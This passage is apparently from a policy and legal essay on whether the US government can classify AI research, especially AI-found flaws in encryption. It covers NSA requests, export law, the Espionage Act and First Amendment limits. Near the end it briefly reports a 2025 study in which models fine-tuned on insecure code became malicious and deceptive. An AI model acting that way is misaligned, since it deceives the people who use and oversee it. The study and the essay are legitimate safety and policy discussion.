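The limit on commercial users is already partly in place. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models do not help develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography". That wording would still let users attack a candidate scheme like HAWK. This is sensible, because NIST holds public competitions so that people will find flaws before anyone relies on a scheme. But cryptographers also test ciphers that are already in use, and their questions look much like an attacker's. If the safeguards block both, outsiders will also find it harder to measure what the models can do, as Anthropic's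 July benchmark was meant to.

### Researchers who could lose their own results

One of Reuters' sources said officials could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and bar them from seeing it. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world. Under a clearance rule, the companies would have to seek exemptions for these experts or give the most important work to Americans.

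US security clearances are normally open only to US citizens. Suppose a Swiss cryptographer at an American company has an AI model analyze a cipher, and the model finds a serious flaw. If officials could classify the finding, the company would have to move the notes, code and model transcripts to a secure system that the cryptographer could not use. The cryptographer might be one of the few people able to tell whether the attack works, and would still remember the main idea. Quist described the same problem for Restricted Data. The Livermore laboratory avoided it by getting clearances for its physicists, but a Swiss citizen would have difficulty getting one.

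A cryptographer in this position might also resign and continue the work in Zurich. The NSA would then have less influence over the research.

### What could bind the companies

Ordinary classification covers cryptology, but only when the information is under government control. The NSA therefore cannot simply declare a flaw secret if a company's own model found it at the company's expense.

A right to a first look would probably not change this. If the NSA controlled a finding once it had a copy, as an official could argue, the government could make any private document secret by asking to see it, and the condition would exclude almost nothing. The NSA can classify its own response, including whether the attack works, which foreign systems it would open and whether the agency already knew about it. A company that asked the NSA to assess an attack might get an answer that most of its researchers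 could not read.

Secrecy orders are even less useful, because a company that finds a flaw in a cipher has little reason to apply for a patent on it, and mathematical methods are hard to patent. An order could cover a new code-breaking machine or a replacement cipher if the company applied for a patent before publishing.

Export law reaches further. Reuters noted that the Commerce Department, not the NSA, has historically guarded against the spread of American cryptography. The department's rules cover equipment, software and technology for defeating encryption as well as providing it. A letter like the one about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could keep code-breaking results from foreign customers and foreign employees, with much the same effect as a clearance rule.

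But these rules do not stop Americans from sharing a finding with other Americans, and they exempt most published information. A company that feared such a letter would have a reason to publish early, which is what the NSA most wants to prevent. A compulsory first look might also make unpublished work lose its exemption as fundamental research, as a national security review can in biology.

Section 798 of the federal criminal code, the 1950 statute on communications intelligence, forbids anyone to knowingly and wilfully disclose classified information about the codes of the United States or a foreign government. Violations carry up to ten years in prison. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, the statute expressly mentions publishing, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant meant any harm.

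It is again unclear whether a company's finding would count as "classified". The statute defines classified information as information that a US agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution for reasons of national security, and it does not mention the executive order or government ownership. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the NSA need only send the company a letter designating its finding as secret. The finding would also have to concern a government's cryptographic system, which is arguable when governments use the same encryption as everyone else.

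This reading seems too broad. It would let an agency create a crime by sending a letter, on a subject where the President's order denies it the power to classify. The House Committee on Government Operations found no evidence in 1980 that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, even though section 798 had been law for 30 years. A judge would probably hold that the section punishes the disclosure of lawfully classified information but gives nobody a new power to classify. A company's lawyers would still take such a letter seriously, since the first person to test the argument would risk prison.

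A contract would solve most of the government's legal problems. If the NSA paid a company to look for weaknesses, officials could classify the results, and section 798 would apply to anyone who knowingly leaked them. The small team that the NSA reportedly asked for could work under such a contract, but if it only keeps the agency informed, its work probably stays private. A contract can also require review before publication, even of unclassified work. However, the company has to agree to the contract, which would not cover work that the company did separately with its own money.

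That leaves a request, which is all the reports describe so far. The NSA can ask, and a company can comply, without any legal authority. Requests can work well when only a few companies matter, as the Atomic Energy Commission found with gas centrifuges in the 1960s. The AI companies also know that another department took Anthropic's best models off the market in June. On 5 December the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, reminded them that they had promised in the "White House Accord" to act responsibly. This is apparently the voluntary agreement that six of them signed in the autumn.

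An informal request gives the companies less protection than a statute might. The NSA has not had to publish its reasons or set an end date, and a court is unlikely to review a request that a company has accepted. The Invention Secrecy Act at least provides for renewals, appeals and compensation. The main disadvantage for the NSA is that its request does not bind a university, a start-up it has not heard of or anyone with a capable open-weight model.

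### Who should decide

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government should decide how AI code-breaking research is conducted and "who sees what when". He told a podcast broadcast on 6 December that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it, and that the government "correctly has decided they get to make" these decisions. No statute clearly gives officials that authority, but there is a reasonable case that they should have it. A serious flaw in common encryption would affect almost everyone who uses the internet, and an AI company has no obvious right to choose who hears about it first. Altman also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with officials who can delay his products.

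Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is surely right about the long run, as the spread of public-key cryptography in the 1970s suggests. But the NSA may not need a monopoly. Secrecy would succeed if the United States could keep a flaw quiet until most people had replaced the vulnerable encryption.

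Whether secrecy can help depends on how long it takes to replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish within months, but an executive order in June gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 for their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Secrecy would have to last for years to protect the slower agencies. It would do little for messages already sent, since the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

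The companies point out in the joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. But the source clearly disliked the pause, and a country's general lag in AI may be a poor guide to its progress in code-breaking, where its intelligence agencies have their own experts. The companies have kept these methods secret themselves and are not asking to publish everything, so their disagreement with the NSA seems to be mainly about whether to continue the research.

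VandeHei reports that some officials fear China could steal the results, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. This is the best argument for a pause, because a thief cannot take an attack that nobody has found. It is a weaker argument for clearances, which would reduce the risk from employees but would not stop hackers from breaking in from outside. A thief who took the model's weights could also have the model repeat the research. Better protection for the most capable models would address both dangers, and the companies say they have tightened their security.

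The proposal for a first look raises a different worry, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Soghoian told Reuters that one never knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge. If the agency learned of a flaw first, it could have the flaw repaired or quietly use it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) gives two reasons for distrust. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which government agencies would hold spare keys, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken cryptography, partly by influencing a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew.

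The second example is more troubling because the NSA exploited its position as a trusted adviser, and a compulsory first look would give it a similar position again. The warning of 2 December counts in the agency's favour. The companies had told the NSA about the weaknesses privately, and it told the public to replace vulnerable encryption sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. But outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has warned them about everything it was shown.

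## Proposals to classify AI research, and the constitutional limits

In late 2026 the NSA could only ask AI companies to pause their code-breaking research, because no statute clearly lets officials classify what a company discovers with its own money. Congress could pass such a statute, modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The idea of classifying AI research became widely known in 2024, when two investors said that White House officials had told them the government could classify the mathematics behind AI.

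### The Andreessen and Horowitz account

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run a large venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Andreessen recalled in Mind Matters that they raised concerns about AI policy with senior White House staff in May 2024. Two months later, they discussed the administration's approach and endorsed Donald Trump in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024). One of their complaints, Fortune (2024) reported, was that AI rules could ban fields of higher mathematics.

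Andreessen gave the best-known version that December, in The Free Press's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He recalled objecting that nobody could lock down AI because the mathematics was taught everywhere. He said the officials answered that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it decided it had to. Horowitz tells a similar story in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026). He told an official that restricting AI models meant outlawing mathematics, and the official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and mentioned nuclear physics in the 1940s.

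Both men describe an official's reply to an objection, and neither mentions a draft law, a list of subjects or a decision to use the power. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that nobody knew how the others in the room remembered the meeting, and that the administration's actual policy was milder.

No official who was there seems to have publicly confirmed or denied the remark. The closest thing to a reply came from Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, in Ezra Klein's interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*. When Klein raised Andreessen's criticism, Buchanan said that officials should understand what they are doing before they act, and that his colleagues had tried to build institutions their successors could use. He did not address classification.

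Sam Altman disputed a different part of the story, the claim that officials wanted only two or three large AI companies. In TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and heard no such plan. His denial is weak evidence because he ran one of the companies that would have benefited.

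The published policy offers little support for Andreessen's account. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented the policy in October 2024 in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*. The memorandum he announced provided for classified tests of AI models but gave nobody the power to classify private research.

If Horowitz quoted the official correctly, the official also overstated the precedent. The Atomic Energy Act covers much less than all of physics, and DOE presumes that mathematics and basic physics are unclassified. Much of the mathematics behind AI is undergraduate calculus and linear algebra, and Congress would have to go much further than it did for the bomb to classify it.

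In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, revived Andreessen's account as evidence against the Biden administration, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). But by June he had left that post and was criticising limits on access to AI models under Trump, as reported in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### Forecasts and bills

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a different route to secrecy in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some kind of national project to build superhuman AI, with the core researchers working in a secure facility. He thought AI companies' security was so poor that China would otherwise get their most important ideas.

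Aschenbrenner imagined that the companies would join more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon. Such a project would hardly need a born-secret law, because research done under a government contract meets the control condition for ordinary classification, and staff would sign nondisclosure agreements before they started. No such project had begun by December 2026, although the team that the NSA reportedly wanted for code-breaking research would be a small version of one.

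No bill of 2025 or 2026 seems to have proposed a born-secret rule for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, came closer than most. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a DOE testing programme, which would include some classified tests, before releasing a model. The bill would make more of the government's testing secret, but developers could still publish their own research.

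The fullest legal study of a classification law is *Governing AI R&D*, by Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with dangers from advanced AI. It examines one policy that would require government approval before a company trains or releases certain models, and another that would let agencies classify kinds of AI research, including private work, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent. The paper leaves open whether research would become secret automatically or only after an official's decision. The choice matters a great deal in court, because researchers can be notified that their work is secret if an official has to decide so first.

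### Which parts of AI are speech

The First Amendment protects research papers, though Mark and Scher think a court might protect commercial research less than academic work. They expect courts to protect the algorithms for training and running models too, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and use them to exchange ideas. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't cover model weights, because nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers are instructions for a machine.

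Their argument about weights is weaker than they suggest. They write that the appeals court in *Bernstein* declined to protect object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but the court took no position on object code because Bernstein's case did not involve any. It also later withdrew its opinion. Another appeals court was more favorable to code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), remarking that a novel written entirely in object code would have the same protection as one in English.

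Model weights could count as speech even though people can't read them, since a compressed film file is also unreadable and the film is speech. Unlike the film's maker, however, a model's developer has no particular message in mind for most of the weights. A laboratory that publishes weights so that other scientists can study them would have a better claim to protection than a company that rents out access. Until a higher court rules, legislators would be unwise to assume that weights are unprotected, and Mark and Scher themselves advise planning for a high level of protection.

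Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's outputs as the product of a tool that amplifies its user's speech, and they doubt that courts will give the model rights of its own. Listeners also have rights, and in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad. But Mark and Scher don't think a listener is enough to turn a machine's text into speech, any more than hearing a tree fall makes the tree a speaker. The model's status hardly matters for a secrecy law, because someone who posts a model's answer online is speaking either way.

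### The standard for a restraint

A court order against publishing classified AI research would be a prior restraint, like the one against *The Progressive*, so the government would have to meet the strict test from the Pentagon Papers case. Classifying the research would not be enough, since the Pentagon Papers were also classified and the newspapers still won.

Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows such an order on the basis of speculative risks, even the risk of human extinction. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and concluded that only hard evidence would be enough. This is the most convincing part of their paper, partly because it counts against a policy they call sound.

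The government could now offer somewhat better evidence of immediate harm on some subjects. A working attack on common encryption would do harm soon after publication, whereas a new training method would do harm only if someone used it to build a dangerous model. But a publisher's lawyer would point out that federal agencies played down the immediate danger when they announced the encryption weaknesses in December 2026.

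The government faces an easier test if it licenses products. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the law sets clear standards, officials decide quickly, a court can review the decision and the government has to justify a refusal. If a licence depends on what a model can do rather than on the ideas it expresses, a court may ask only whether the rule substantially serves an important public interest. Courts have upheld limits on software several times for similar reasons. In one case, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charge stand.

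A rule aimed at content, such as instructions for biological weapons, would have to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. Here Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from training two designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

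*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* is a weaker precedent for classifying AI research than supporters of classification claim. The American group in that case wanted to work directly with named terrorist organisations, and the Court said it was not suggesting that a ban on independent speech would survive, even if the speech helped terrorists. A scientist who publishes a paper for the whole world is speaking independently. Congress could not avoid this limit by calling a ban on papers a licensing requirement, because licensing of the press is the original form of prior restraint.

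### Authority from Congress

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can now classify private AI research or forbid the release of weights. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to make AI companies report on their work, would not help much, because Congress wrote it to secure scarce supplies, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights.

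They are right about classification, but the Commerce Department went further in restricting access to models than a reader of their paper would expect. In June 2026, it used export law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions within three weeks, so it remains unknown whether a judge would have demanded clearer authority.

Even with a new statute, an agency would be slow to issue rules. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft rule and another 90 to review the final version, with one to six months of public comment in between. Approval to collect information from companies takes up to 208 days by Mark and Scher's count, though the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these requirements.

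Exemptions would also remove one of the few chances outsiders have to tell officials that a secrecy rule is too broad. In July 2026, DOE withdrew the expiry clause for its classification rule because of critical comments. A born-secret statute would avoid the delay, since its definition would apply from the first day, but Congress itself would have to amend the definition whenever the field changed.

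### The process owed to a developer

Mark and Scher discuss fair procedure mainly under the Fourteenth Amendment, which binds the states. The Fifth Amendment places the same requirement on the federal government. Courts weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much an extra safeguard would burden the government. The person usually gets notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker.

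In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing later, as when it seizes spoiled food. Mark and Scher think a dangerous model would qualify as an emergency. They advise Congress to state exactly when a developer becomes entitled to a licence and to let licences expire, because a developer with an indefinite licence would have an indefinite claim to it.

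This advice about licences is sensible, but the proposal covers the researcher whose work becomes secret in much less detail. It would copy the procedures of the Atomic Energy Act. DOE's version of those procedures is a poor model because it sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision on private information and allows no appeal outside the department. Under a literal reading of the born-secret doctrine, researchers lose the right to publish before any official has seen their work, so nobody could have notified them. Vague terms in the law would also create a high risk of mistakes.

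Developers can win in court when they know what the government has done. On 27 August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic in its suit over the government's blacklisting of the company. According to Mint Research (2026), she refused to delay her permanent injunction for seven days because the government had already been under her preliminary order for more than five months. Anthropic could make its case publicly, but a company fighting a classification decision would have to argue much of its case in closed hearings that its foreign researchers could not attend.

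### Whether secrecy takes property

Mark and Scher note that companies might also have a Fifth Amendment claim to compensation for their investment in a restricted model, but they do not discuss this further.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property and that the government can take them by disclosing what it had promised to keep confidential. A classification law would instead protect the secret from competitors, and the owner might be able to keep using it. A court would probably apply the *Penn Central* (1978) test and weigh the owner's financial loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action.

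The outcome would depend on what became secret. A company that already hides its training methods would lose little if they were classified, as Silex's owners found when their uranium enrichment process was classified, but a company that could not sell a finished model might lose billions. The government would cite in reply *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), in which the Court refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that officials had closed during the Second World War.

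Officials might also take a copy of the weights for their own use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that requiring farmers to hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking. A developer could cite the case, although the developer would still have the original weights, while the farmers lost the raisins they handed over.

An academic would usually get no compensation, because an unpublished paper has no market price even if a career depends on it. Even a successful claim would bring only money, and the research would stay secret.

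### Would a statute be worth it?

A statute could prevent publication, which matters because nobody can recall a paper or a set of weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A voluntary request prevents publication only while every company cooperates. The case for a legal power is therefore strongest where one disclosure could do great harm and nobody has a defence ready.

Supporters of classification also cite the risk of theft. Andreessen himself called OpenAI the "security equivalent of swiss cheese" in March 2024 (Hetzner, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, 2024). But Congress could require guarded buildings, vetted staff and better computer security without classifying anything. Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union copied the American bomb part for part despite the secrecy. He concludes that classification did nothing positive, but one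 failure to stop spies doesn't prove that.

Secrecy might also preserve an American lead, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 but did not publish its training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of similar ability and described how it had trained it. A delay of a few months might give people time to repair a flaw, but it would be much less useful for keeping a general method from China permanently.

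Only nine countries have the bomb, and no terrorist group is known to have it. Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may have helped limit its spread. They also acknowledge that a bomb needs materials the public can't easily get, and the Livermore experiment suggests that getting these materials was the greater obstacle. AI developers need large numbers of chips, but companies sell chips openly and researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. An AI secrecy law would therefore have to rely more on controlling knowledge, which is harder to do in AI than in nuclear weapons research.

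The law would also suppress some safety research. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models sometimes became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher cite this work as evidence of how poorly people understand training. Developers can learn about a danger from the research, but a malicious person can also learn how to produce it, so a cautious classification officer might well have kept the work secret. Engineers at other companies would then have had to discover the problem for themselves.

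Most foreign researchers could not get clearances, so they would lose access even to secrets they had helped create. Allied governments would need agreements like the one Australia signed for SILEX. Administration would also be expensive. In his review of Wellerstein's book, the historian Steven Shapin puts the cost of the whole American classification system at almost $17 billion in 2016.

Reactions to the secret 2026 framework for testing AI models showed how critics would respond to classifying AI research. In Rocco's *Closed-door AI framework leaves public in the dark*, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that a rulebook restrains companies only if outsiders know the rules. A Semafor columnist pointed out that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or run secret safety tests on cars. These comparisons are fair for the rules and the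 list of models reviewed, but less so for the test questions.

### Does AI fit the nuclear pattern?

Congress could define Restricted Data fairly easily because atomic weapons and special nuclear material are physical, and few people outside the field need to know how to make them. A similar definition for AI, such as "all data concerning the design or use of advanced AI", would cover work on translation, medical scans and chip design. Researchers can use the same training method for all of these, so they could not tell from a paper's subject whether it was secret.

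The government has restricted ciphers and bomb designs, which also rely on mathematics, so Horowitz's slogan that AI is mathematics does not rule out regulation. But Congress would have to base the restrictions on something other than subject matter, perhaps the computing power behind a model or the harm a particular finding could do.

In 1946 the government also employed most of the people who understood the secret, and its weapons laboratories could judge whether an outsider had found it. AI companies have much of the expertise in their field, and officials learned about the weaknesses in encryption from those companies. DOE has decades of guides to what is secret in weapon design, while an AI classification office would start with almost none. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, but far more people can understand a new idea about training or test it on a small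 model.

A narrower law would fit AI better than a copy of the Atomic Energy Act. It could cover specific findings, such as a working attack on widely used encryption, and require the government to justify secrecy to a judge, set an end date and compensate people for their losses. Admiral Inman proposed much of this for cryptography in 1979. Such a law would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a born-secret rule, and the secrecy could end once the flaw was repaired. However, a foreign laboratory that found the same attack would still be free to publish it.
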